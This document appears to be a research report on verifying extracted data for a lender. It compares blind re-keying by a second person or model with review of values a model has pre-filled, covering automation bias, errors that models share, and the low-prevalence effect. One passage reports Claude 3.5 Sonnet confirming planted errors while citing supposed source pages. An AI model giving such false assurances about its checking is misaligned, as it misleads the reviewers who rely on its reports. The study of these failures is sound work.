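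Barchard and Pace reply that a few errors can seriously distort results. In their experiment, 66% of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a test's questions measure the same thing. Some were wrong by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. They also note that one typing error can reduce a moderate correlation to zero. Their argument is strong for small studies like theirs, with 30 data sheets, where one extreme value can change the results a lot, but weaker for a large trial that screens out impossible values.

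Errors blur the difference between treatments, so a trial with many errors needs more patients to have the same chance of detecting a real effect. Garza and colleagues say that published error rates are high enough to require samples at least 20% larger. Recruiting patients is expensive, so saving money on data quality could cost more overall. But the highest error rates come from abstracting data from medical records, which double entry doesn't improve. A trial with money to spend on accuracy would usually do better to have a second person read the records.

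For trials, the critics have a good case when the forms are simple and the typists are accurate. Their case is weaker for a lender. A trial uses its data to calculate averages, but a lender uses each applicant's data to make a decision about that applicant, and an error in her income doesn't cancel out against an error in someone else's. Re-keying also finds more errors when the first entry is worse. A keyer who catches 88.3% of errors finds one for every 113 fields she types if 1% of the machine's values are wrong. At OCBC's error rate on payslips, about 3%, she would find one in every 37, provided that she catches a machine's errors as often as the Japanese operators caught each other's.

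## What do people do with a pre-filled value that is wrong?

The typists in these experiments began with an empty box, but in confirm-or-correct review the box is already filled, which changes what the reviewer looks for. Suppose the applicant's payslip shows gross pay of 4,150.00 and net pay of 3,412.50, and the machine has put the gross figure in the net pay field. A person with an empty box has to find the line labelled "net pay". A reviewer who sees 4,150.00 may instead look for that number, find it on the payslip because the machine copied it from there, and accept it.

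Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on a first suggestion, and confirmation bias is the tendency to notice evidence for a belief and overlook evidence against it. A reviewer who checks a pre-filled 4,150.00 by looking for 4,150.00 in the source is prone to both, and together they help to explain automation bias. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a commentary on using language models to extract data from research papers, Macnamara (2026) argues that people may defer to AI even more than to older software, because many AI systems imitate expert judgement. They may also do so without noticing.

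### Four reasons for accepting a wrong value

To explain why people accept wrong values, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) applies four principles from Lyberg and colleagues' work on dependent verification to people who check AI output.

People may accept a wrong value to save mental effort. Accepting 4,150.00 takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right figure, typing it and perhaps giving a reason for the change. Survey researchers know this behaviour well, since some respondents choose answers that avoid follow-up questions.

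People also rely on rules of thumb instead of judging each value. If the first ten fields on the screen are right, a reviewer may decide that the machine is reliable and check the other forty lightly.

Reviewers' feelings about the software can also outweigh their reasoning. Those who like it or think it competent are more inclined to accept what it produces. Macnamara cites research in which people who found an AI system more useful agreed more often with its wrong answers.

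A model can read four lines of a payslip correctly and take the fifth value from the wrong place, but people expect a system to behave logically. If the employer, pay date and gross pay are correct, a mistake in the next box seems unlikely, and a reviewer who finds a figure odd may assume there is a reason for it.

Researchers call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion. In research that Beck and colleagues cite, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes then avoided it, even though it did better than humans overall. A reviewer with this aversion catches more errors but also makes more false corrections, so an experiment has to count both.

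### A test with 2,784 reviewers

Beck and colleagues ran such an experiment online. *Bias in the Loop* (*Harvard Data Science Review*, 2026) reports the same main results as its 2025 preprint. The more detailed figures below come from the preprint.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant had to judge whether the value was correct. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from the rest of its value chain. The rules for a valid figure, such as covering the whole company and being in tonnes, stayed at the bottom of the screen.

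The researchers wrote the pre-filled values themselves, without using AI, so that they could control which ones were wrong and in what way. They copied the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. They knew the right answers because experts had already extracted them.

The researchers varied three parts of the task, with two versions of each. They randomly assigned people to the eight combinations, with an average of about 350 people in each. One group, for example, had to type corrections, saw three wrong values at the start and could earn a bonus. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, because the first three were part of what they varied.

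| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the seven scored tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a value | Mark it as incorrect, or mark it as incorrect and type the right value | With typing, fewer corrections, more misses and fewer false corrections |
| The first three values | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Bonus pay | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

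Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so a participant who rejected every value would have scored 57%. Participants averaged about 67%.

### Which errors people caught

The wrong values were of four types. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a misspelling, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures for the wrong year or the wrong scope, which were correct numbers from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke one of the rules.

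If each type occurred once among the four wrong values, the average detection rate was about 67%. At the Japanese kidney registry, a different operator reading aloud caught 59.5% of errors and double entry caught 88.3%, though those tasks were very different from this one.

Extraction software makes the same kinds of error on financial documents, and Jin and colleagues found at OCBC that values that break a field's definition are already common there. If software gets better at reading characters but not at applying definitions, definition errors will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. The reviewers' detection rate would then fall even if they worked as carefully as before.

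Automation bias probably doesn't fully explain why participants caught only 31% of the errors. Only 21% of them accepted one of the three correct values, which came from a BlackBerry table and looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two accepted ways to calculate emissions from purchased electricity. Most would have accepted it if they had been deferring to the AI, so many must have been trying to apply the rules and getting them wrong. Analysts who know their lender's definition of income should catch more than 31% of such errors, but the participants were members of the public recruited through a paid research website, so the experiment can't show how many more.

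### What changed their behaviour

Participants rejected fewer of the AI's values when they had to type the right value after each rejection. Confirm-or-correct review usually imposes the same extra work. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge whether each value is right and another supply the corrections. Blind re-keying also removes the incentive to accept a value to avoid typing, because the reviewer types every value anyway.

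Participants who had to type corrections missed more wrong values but also changed fewer right ones, so overall accuracy was similar. They were slightly more accurate in the raw figures, 68% against 66%, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and attitude to AI. The BlackBerry table probably contributed to the similar result, since anything that made people less likely to reject a value would have raised their score on it.

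A lender can't treat the two effects as equal. Right values far outnumber wrong ones in the invented bank, so requiring typed corrections could improve its overall accuracy while letting more of the machine's errors through. If the bank sends every changed value to a second person, that person can undo the false corrections, but no one rechecks the errors the first person missed.

Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 3,187 people answered six questions about AI and automation, and 1,230 of them later did the task. The more sceptical half of this group rejected more values. They made more false corrections but were more accurate overall because they accepted fewer wrong values. Participants recruited without the survey performed much like the less sceptical half, so an employer who hires reviewers without asking about their attitudes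 may get a similar group.

The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in some other way that made them better checkers. The link between scepticism and better checking remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. Hiring reviewers for their distrust of AI would still be risky for a bank, because sceptics also change more values that were already correct.

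People who first saw three wrong values handled the next seven much like people who first saw three right ones. This is surprising because in an earlier study that Beck and colleagues cite, users relied on a system more when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Participants may have judged each table separately, or three examples may not have been enough to change their existing opinions of AI. Early errors also can't make people more careful unless they notice them.

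Bonus pay had no meaningful effect either. Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and one in ten could win a further £0.75, so the bonus was worth 7.5 pence on average. A larger reward might have worked. People may also have been trying hard already without knowing the rules, which more money could not have taught them. Macnamara cites some research in which people who felt more responsible for a result relied more on an algorithm's decisions, so motivating people more doesn't necessarily make them check more independently.

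Participants took about as long on values they judged correctly as on values they misjudged, an average of 55 seconds each. They also spent about as long on pre-filled values that were wrong (54 seconds) as on those that were right (55 seconds). People who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors after adjustment, but they made more false corrections.

The experiment had no group that extracted the values without a suggestion, which Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A person with an empty box might have copied the same rule-breaking figure from the table, in which case the suggestion did no harm. The detection rates therefore measure how well people check a prefill, but not how much worse they do because of it. The test also had far more errors than a bank's files would, and rare errors are harder to catch.

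### Voters and their printed ballots

Participants in this experiment had the source table on the screen and one value to judge. In everyday settings, many people don't compare the value with its source at all, as a study of voting machines found. In parts of the United States, voters choose candidates on a touchscreen and the machine prints a paper ballot, which they can check before scanning it. For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) set up a realistic polling place with 241 participants and altered the machines to put an error on every printout. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

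The voters had an advantage over a bank's reviewer because they had just made the choices and did not have to look them up. Most of them missed the error because they did not read the printout, so the main risk with a review screen may be that reviewers accept values without opening the document. But checking was not the voters' job, so 6.6% is far too pessimistic a guide to how paid reviewers would perform.

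Voters were more likely to detect errors on the printout when poll workers told them to check it or when they had a written list of the candidates they were to vote for. The list works somewhat like a blind first entry because it gives the voter a record made independently of the machine.

### Errors that reviewers share

People who prepare text for language research have long corrected a machine's work instead of starting from scratch. A program might first label every word as a noun, a verb and so on, which researchers call pre-annotation, and a person then fixes the mistakes. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, found that pre-annotation improved both speed and quality but also introduced biases. Beck and colleagues cite them for the finding that errors left after pre-annotation are more systematic and less random than the errors people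 make unaided.

Comparing two people's work reveals most random errors but not systematic ones. If both start from the same wrong label, both may accept it, and the comparison will show no disagreement. Beck and colleagues point out that many studies judged the quality of pre-annotated text by how often annotators agreed, which may make the quality look better than it is.

A bank would have the same problem if it showed two reviewers the same pre-filled value. If both accept 4,150.00 as the applicant's net pay, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right, because one machine error could have misled them both. Blind re-keying avoids this because the reviewers don't see the machine's value.

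### How a reviewed prefill can still win

People do not necessarily do better without the machine's help. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared extraction with and without AI during six real systematic reviews, which gather and combine all the research on a question. In one arm, a version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, extracted the data from the published papers and a person verified it. In the other arm, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 items from 63 studies, and adjudicators did not know which arm an item came from.

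The reviewed AI extraction had errors in 9.0% of items (about 840), against 11.0% (about 1,030) for the human-only process. Major errors, which could lead to false conclusions, were almost equally common, at 2.5% with AI and 2.7% without it. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study, about a third of the 125 minutes people needed without it.

The AI-assisted process did not save time in every review. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a presentation on the same study, gives times for each review. For one on nerve blocks in heart and chest surgery, the AI-assisted process took 85 minutes, compared with 60.

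The presentation also breaks down the errors that remained.

| Type of error | AI-assisted, share of all items | Human-only, share of all items |
|---|---|---|
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Half of the AI's advantage came from missing fewer items. Invented data were the only type of error more common in the AI arm, which means that the person verifying the values failed to catch some invented ones.

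In both arms, reviewers probably confirmed or corrected values that had already been extracted. Gartlehner describes the model as replacing one human in the usual process, which suggests that in the human-only arm one person extracted the data and another checked it. If so, the study shows that a model can be a better first extractor than a person, but it doesn't show that seeing the first answer is harmless. The adjudicators went back to the papers only where the two arms disagreed, so an error that both arms made would have counted as correct.

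The stricter practice is for two people to extract the data independently. Cochrane, the main organisation for systematic reviews in medicine, requires this for outcome data. Gartlehner lists earlier studies that found error rates of 34% to 36% for one person alone, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the work, and 14% to 16% for two independent extractors. The gap between verification and independent extraction is small, but the figures come from different studies, so we can't tell from them which is better.

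A reviewer can miss many errors and still finish with a better result than a person working unaided, depending on how often the machine and the unaided person are wrong. Let e be the share of values the machine gets wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate, and f the share of right values she wrongly changes. After review, the share still wrong is

e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f.

If f is close to zero and a person working unaided gets a share h of items wrong, reviewing pre-filled values leaves fewer errors than working unaided whenever d is greater than 1 − h/e. For example, if the machine gets 18% of items wrong and an unaided person gets 11% wrong, the reviewer needs to catch only 39% of the machine's errors to match the unaided person. If she catches half, 9% of the items remain wrong, the same as in Gartlehner's AI-assisted arm.

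When a task is easy for people, it is much harder for a reviewer correcting a model's output to match a person's accuracy. On the ultrasound reports that Li and colleagues used, the research assistant got 1.6% of fields wrong and the best language model got 14.0% wrong. A reviewer would have to catch 89% of that model's errors to match the assistant. If the reviewer caught 67%, the average in the emissions experiment, about 4.6% of the fields would still be wrong, nearly three times the assistant's rate.

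In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (Neuse, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), three junior doctors and a medical student at Mount Sinai in New York extracted facts such as the date of diagnosis from patients' records. Each covered ten patients by reading the notes and ten by reviewing values that a language model had extracted. They got only 68% of values right unaided and 89% with the model, and their median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes to 3.6.

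The patients had a median of 279 notes each, and Neuse and colleagues think the unaided readers did worse because they stopped at the first plausible value or overlooked a mention. The two methods were about equally accurate for facts that are easy to find, such as whether the patient smoked. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only four participants. Some of the gain may also have come from the assisted screen showing the source passage for each value.

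A loan file contains some values that are easy to find and others that are hard. Net pay is easy to find on a payslip, and a person who types it from the page will seldom get it wrong, so a reviewer checking a pre-filled value must catch nearly every error to be as accurate. A pre-filled value is more likely to help with 81 pages of company accounts, where a person working without one may copy the wrong figure or give up.

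A prefill helps much less when the machine has missed a value. The clinicians could not add values the model had not found, and when Neuse and colleagues tested the model alone, it returned nothing for three of twelve variables. Macnamara uses the term "illusion of exploratory breadth" for a related mistake, in which people think they have considered everything when they have seen only what the AI gave them. For example, a reviewer may carefully check each debt on an extracted list and never ask whether the bank statements show another.

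Independent replications of Gartlehner's result are hard to find. Mishra, Vats and Wang, in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, searched three medical databases in May 2026 for studies published since January 2025. Seven qualified, but the only accuracy comparison they quote is 91.0% for AI-assisted extraction against 89.0% for human-only extraction, the same figures as Gartlehner's. A plan for a similar comparison, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, appeared in June 2026. It uses a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 medical trials, but a person will verify the first extraction in both arms, so it won't measure the effect of seeing a prefill either.

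Macnamara proposes an experiment that would come closer. Skilled researchers would be randomly assigned to four groups and extract data from the same papers. One group would use AI as an assistant, another as a judge and a third as an independent second coder, while the fourth would work without AI. The last group would provide the comparison that the emissions experiment lacked, and the group with an independent coder would resemble blind re-keying with a machine as one of the two keyers. Macnamara suspects that people may defer more to an AI judge or independent coder than to an AI they think of as an assistant, and may then cut short their own search.

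## Can a machine count as one of two independent keyers?

When a person re-keys a field that a machine has already read, the machine is one of the two keyers. Statistical agencies trusted a match between two clerks because people who work separately seldom make the same mistake. A bank that accepts every match between a person and a machine assumes that they, too, seldom make the same mistake. If it replaces the person with a second machine, it assumes the same of the two machines.

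### How many errors get through a comparison

Comparison software passes a wrong value only when both entries are wrong and identical. The chance of that for any one field is

P(machine wrong) × P(person wrong, given that the machine is wrong) × P(same wrong value, given that both are wrong).

If the errors are independent, the middle term is the person's ordinary error rate. Suppose the invented bank's machine gets 1% of fields wrong, its keyers get 0.3% wrong, and two wrong entries for the same field match one time in ten. The chance that both enter the same wrong value is then 0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1, or three in a million. At 50,000 fields a day, about 0.15 wrong values pass each day, or roughly one a week.

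Suppose that 20% of the machine's errors come from ambiguous sources that mislead the person in the same way, like the payslip total that includes a one-off bonus. Those 100 of the day's 500 errors all pass because the two entries match. The other 400 behave as before and add 0.12 undetected errors on average.

In general, if N is the number of fields, e the machine's error rate, s the share of its errors that the person repeats, h the person's rate of slips and c the chance that two unrelated errors coincide, the number of wrong values that pass is

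N × e × [s + (1 − s) × h × c].

| Share of the machine's errors that the person repeats | Wrong values passed per day, keyer slips on 0.3% of fields | Wrong values passed per day, keyer slips on 0.15% of fields |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 5% | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 20% | 100.1 | 100.1 |

Halving the keyer's slips makes a difference only in the top row. Shared causes produce more matching errors than coincidence does once they account for more than three in 10,000 of the machine's errors. A better machine helps only if it makes fewer errors on the ambiguous documents, since a model that made none of the other 400 errors would still make the 100 on those documents.

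A wrong value can pass only if the person also gets it wrong, so the keyers' error rate limits how many can pass. In the example, the keyers make 150 slips a day and repeat 100 of the machine's errors, so they get about 0.5% of fields wrong. If a bank with the same number of fields found that its keyers got only 0.1% wrong, at most 50 wrong values a day could pass as matches.

Errors can also survive adjudication. With independent errors, the software reports about 650 mismatches a day, 500 from the machine's errors and 150 from the keyers' slips. If the adjudicator settled 5% of them wrongly, about 32 wrong values would remain, far more than the 0.15 that pass as matches. A bank whose keyers are independent should therefore worry more about adjudication than about errors that match.

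Two people aren't fully independent either. At the Japanese kidney registry, a second operator's re-keying missed 42 of the 358 errors (11.7%), when it would have missed almost none if the two operators' errors were independent. The operator may have noticed some of those 42 mismatches and resolved them incorrectly. Even so, the figure suggests that, in plain copying, a second person could realistically repeat several per cent of the first person's errors.

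### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

The ultrasound study by Li and colleagues is the most direct evidence on this question. Their best model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of fields with a fixed list of options. It often left these blank or chose the wrong term, and it had trouble with negation, as when a report rules out a finding. Li and colleagues describe this pattern of errors as complementary to that of the research assistant, who made few mistakes, mostly data-entry slips.

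The study did not count how often the assistant and the model were both wrong on the same field, but their accuracy figures limit how often this could have happened. The 49 reports contained 9,065 fields, of which the assistant got about 145 wrong and the model about 1,270. Even if every one of the assistant's errors had matched the model's, blind re-keying by the assistant would have exposed about 89% of the model's errors on these reports. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 20 fields, often with different values.

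That result depends on an assistant who rarely made mistakes, and it may not carry over to fields whose definitions are unclear. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had three doctoral students and 13 language models answer yes-or-no questions about texts from 14 political science studies, such as whether a text concerned taxes, using the same written instructions. The same texts were hard for the students and the models. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, the models' agreement with one student averaged about 0.89 when the other two students agreed with each other, and 0.66 when they didn't.

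Two keyers can both find the same text hard to read without making the same error. If each is guessing between two readings, they will differ about half the time, and the software will report a mismatch. The rest of the time they will agree, sometimes on the wrong reading. A payslip that shows pay with and without a bonus gives keyers a similar choice.

Clearer instructions help with this problem. For one study, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the definitions and added rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the three students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and several recent models agreed with the students at similar levels. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions. Agreement can't show that the instructions are right, though. If a lender writes down the wrong rule for income, a person and a model that both apply it correctly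 will agree on the wrong value.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) gives a way to estimate the shared part. Two people who did not help write the answer key label a small sample without time pressure, following the same instructions as the model. The researchers attribute the systematic errors these two people make to the task rather than the model. The method assumes that an ambiguous task misleads both people and models, which the political science results make plausible.

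People's and models' errors overlapped much less in a study of spotting fake images. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four models to tell real photographs, of things such as damaged goods and receipts, from AI-generated ones. They measured how much each pair of judges tended to be right on the same images, using a correlation that is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if they are always right and wrong together. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between models. People did worst on receipts (60.8% correct), which was the best model's strongest category (90.0%). Spotting fakes is very different from reading payslips, but the lower correlation between people and models suggests that a person may add more to a model's reading than a second model would.

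A model can also be the second keyer, with a person as the first. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025) reports that the model agreed with human reviewers on 92.4% of the data and got 5.2% wrong, and concludes that it can do the second reviewer's job. But the agreement rate mainly predicts how many items the adjudicator will have to resolve, about one in 13, and the error rate describes the model alone. To judge the pair, a reader would need to know how often the person and the model gave the same wrong answer.

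### When two models agree

A second model is attractive because it is cheap. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 48 fields from eight papers on knee surgery. The two together cost $3.22, less than a cent per field. Some document systems already use more than one model. In the pipeline that *MADP* (2026) describes, several models read the same document, the system raises its confidence in values they agree on, and people review the rest.

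*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (2025) reports an early test of the idea. GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 variables from papers on clinical trials. On the 17 test papers they agreed on 342 of 391 values, and 94% of the agreed values were correct. Where they disagreed, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%.

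Values the models agreed on were clearly more likely to be right, but about 20 of them were still wrong. Each model made between 45 and 50 errors, so comparing the two missed a little over 40% of either model's errors. If the models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on only about six values, and seldom with the same answer. At the same miss rate, the invented bank would pass more than 200 of its 500 wrong values a day, compared with about 60 if a person caught errors as often as the registry's second operator. The documents and the models were different, so this is only a rough guide.

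The researchers then showed each model the other's answer wherever the two disagreed and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed values, and 76% of those were correct. This halved the number of disputes left for a person to resolve but added about six wrong values to the agreed ones. Once a model has seen the other's answer, its agreement is weaker evidence than a match between two blind readings.

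Newer models still share errors. Vivekanantha and colleagues judged GPT-5.2 wrong on 25 of the 384 fields and Gemini 3 Pro wrong on 21. If the models' errors were independent, both would have been wrong on one or two fields, but both were wrong on 15. On another 28 fields, both models were only partly right, for instance giving an average without its range. Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 pairs of wrong answers were identical, and any that differed would have shown up as mismatches. They report in their summary that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1% of fields, but the counts in their results add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3%. Either figure overstates what comparing the answers can achieve, because software can't tell which of two different answers is right.

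Using more models doesn't remove the problem, because they can all give the same wrong answer. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, ran four leading models on 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of 1,994 items, and 129 of those answers (14.2%) didn't match the experts' key. Many of the 129 differed only in wording, but 43 of the 910 (4.7%) were still wrong after the researchers allowed for that. Agreement was much more reliable for some types of variable than for others.

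| Difficulty of the variable | Items on which all four models agreed | Share that exactly matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% |

These figures count only strict matches, so they understate accuracy, and 21 items are too few for a precise rate. The pattern still fits the earlier arithmetic, since agreement is the weakest evidence of accuracy where a value takes interpretation. Sanlier and colleagues estimate that a reviewer could save 59% of the effort by accepting unanimous answers and quickly checking those where three models agreed. They assumed that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review and did not time anyone. The bank would also have to accept the unanimous errors.

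The four models in that study could also have made the same errors because they all worked from the same OCR text. If the OCR software had misread a digit, every model would have received the wrong one. The researchers spot-checked the text and found no systematic failures, but the papers were clean digital files. With scanned payslips, a second model needs to read the image itself, or at least the output of a different OCR program.

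### Why models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, covering 71 models, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against one third expected by chance. In another, covering 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies, so using two of the best models from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence.

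Pooling many models can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but was often outvoted.

Wrong answers should coincide less often in data extraction than on multiple-choice questions, because a wrong income could be almost any number. But a document usually contains a few tempting wrong values, such as gross pay beside net pay or last year's figure beside this year's, and readers who go wrong tend to pick one of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by using other models' wrong answers to estimate, for each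 question, how likely two models' wrong answers are to match by chance. The one-in-ten chance in the bank example would be too low for a field with one tempting wrong value.

The same paper's measure of shared failure fits blind re-keying well because it captures the errors that comparing two entries would miss. It is the percentage of cases where two models gave the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one was wrong. For GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus on the clinical trials, that was about 20 of 69, or 30%.

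Changing how the second reading works may help more than changing the model. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reads each invoice in two ways. One pass looks for the value of each field, and the other goes through the document and lists the values it finds. A model that skips a line when searching for "net pay" may still list the figure in the second pass. Kumar combines disagreement between the passes with signs such as poor image quality to rate each value. On a set of invoices where the extraction was wrong 26% of the time, 99.1% of the values with the highest ratings were correct. The system used all the signals together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the two readings.

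### A model that checks the first answer

A model can also do confirm-or-correct review. At Box, Han and Jalagam gave a grading model the text of a contract, the list of fields and the values returned by an extraction model. The grader scored every field and supplied a new value where it marked the old one wrong. On a public collection of contracts, the extraction model's values matched the answer key 73.3% of the time and the grader's matched 80.5%. On hard cases the match rate rose more, from 61.1% to 76.6%. Han and Jalagam suggest that checking a candidate value is easier than finding one from scratch.

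The comparison can't confirm that explanation, because no grader worked without the first model's answers. The grader may have been better at reading contracts, or a second attempt may have helped whether or not it saw the first.

The published match rates also show how much the grader missed. It agreed with the extraction model on 86.3% of values, so it changed 13.7%, although 26.7% were wrong. Assuming that each value either matched or didn't, the grader detected at most 51% of the wrong values, if every value it changed was wrong, and at least 39%, allowing for correct values it may have changed. That is close to the Swedish rule of thumb that human dependent verifiers detect half of errors.

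A second test went much worse. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and town planning. They then planted 39 errors in the data and asked again, and the model detected two. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates and missed every case where the researchers had swapped the contents of two columns or two rows. For many of the wrong cells, it cited the page the text supposedly came from.

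The tasks differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. Box's grader received one contract at a time and had to score every field. Most fields were short facts, such as the parties or the governing law. Claude received five documents at once, along with a research protocol, an extraction guide and a spreadsheet, and much of the data consisted of long passages about the strengths and weaknesses of policies. Text moved to the wrong column still came from the right document, so it looked plausible. But a publication date is a simple fact, so the missed dates suggest that Claude hardly compared the spreadsheet with the documents. Stewart-Evans and colleagues also conclude that Claude's comparison was limited and inconsistent.

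The two results are also closer than they look, because 80.5% is a final accuracy and 2 out of 39 is a detection rate. Box's grader detected about half the errors at best, and Claude detected 5%. For a bank, the false page numbers are the more worrying finding, because a reviewer who sees a page reference will probably assume that the model has looked there. A program can check whether the value appears on the cited page, but not whether it is the right value for the field.

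Models are particularly poor at checking their own work. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, had three models extract data from 58 medical trials and then review their own answers against the papers. The review raised the share of expected values they found by only 1.8 percentage points on average. About 88% of errors were omissions, and a model that misses a value once will often miss it again. Merging the three models' answers raised the share by 5.9 points, although the merged result was slightly worse than the best model alone. Rewriting the instructions to name the outcomes that mattered in each medical field helped more, raising the share by 14.8 points.

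All of these checkers are older models, and current ones would probably catch more errors. To learn whether a model should see the first answer, a bank could run the same model on the same files, once as a blind second keyer and once as a checker, and count the wrong values that get through each time.

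## What happens to checking when errors are rare?

Anyone who runs such a comparison with people has to choose how many test values are wrong. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, four of the seven scored values were wrong. At the invented bank, one value in 100 is wrong, so a reviewer may accept a hundred right values before she meets a wrong one. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. They have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for an object in a picture, so applying their results to loan files takes care.

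### The baggage experiments

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants searched crowded pictures, somewhat like airport scanner images, for a target object. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

The pictures in the original experiment were artificial, but *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) describes a repeat with x-ray images of bags that held up to 18 objects and sometimes a gun or a knife. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) cite studies that found the low-prevalence effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers noticed fewer road hazards when hazards were rare.

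### A higher threshold or a shorter search

Psychologists give two main explanations. People may demand more evidence before they report a target, or they may give up the search sooner. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, helps to tell these explanations apart.

Suppose a reviewer compares each pre-filled value with the payslip and feels some level of suspicion about it. Her suspicion averages 0 for right values and 4 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. She changes a value if her suspicion passes a threshold, called her decision criterion. The distance between the two averages is her sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she can tell right values from wrong ones.

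If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false corrections equally, her best threshold is

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′,

where p is the share of values that are wrong. The table gives the results for d′ = 4.

| Share of values that are wrong | Best threshold | Wrong values caught | Right values changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.15 | 80% | 0.08% |
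| 0.1% | 3.73 | 61% | 0.01% |

The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in every row. She catches a smaller share of errors in the lower rows because a slightly odd value is more likely to be right when nearly all values are right, so it makes sense to leave it alone. The rates in the middle row are close to those assumed for the invented bank, where reviewers catch 80% of errors and change one right value in 1,000.

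The other explanation is that she stops looking sooner. Researchers call the point at which a person gives up a search the quitting threshold. If the reviewer stops opening the payslip for a quarter of the fields, she catches 60% of the errors instead of 80%, almost the same drop as between the last two rows of the table. But she makes only about a quarter fewer false corrections, while a reviewer who raises her threshold for making a correction to 3.73 makes almost none. A bank whose reviewers catch fewer errors could therefore look at their false corrections for a hint about the cause.

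Most of the evidence favours the change in criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "no target" by a very large 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity hardly changed. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably.

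Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. The criterion and the amount of searching can change separately. Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* quotes the abstract of a baggage experiment in which 98% of the bags contained a target. The criterion moved the other way, toward answering "target present", and false alarms rose, but people did not give that answer any faster.

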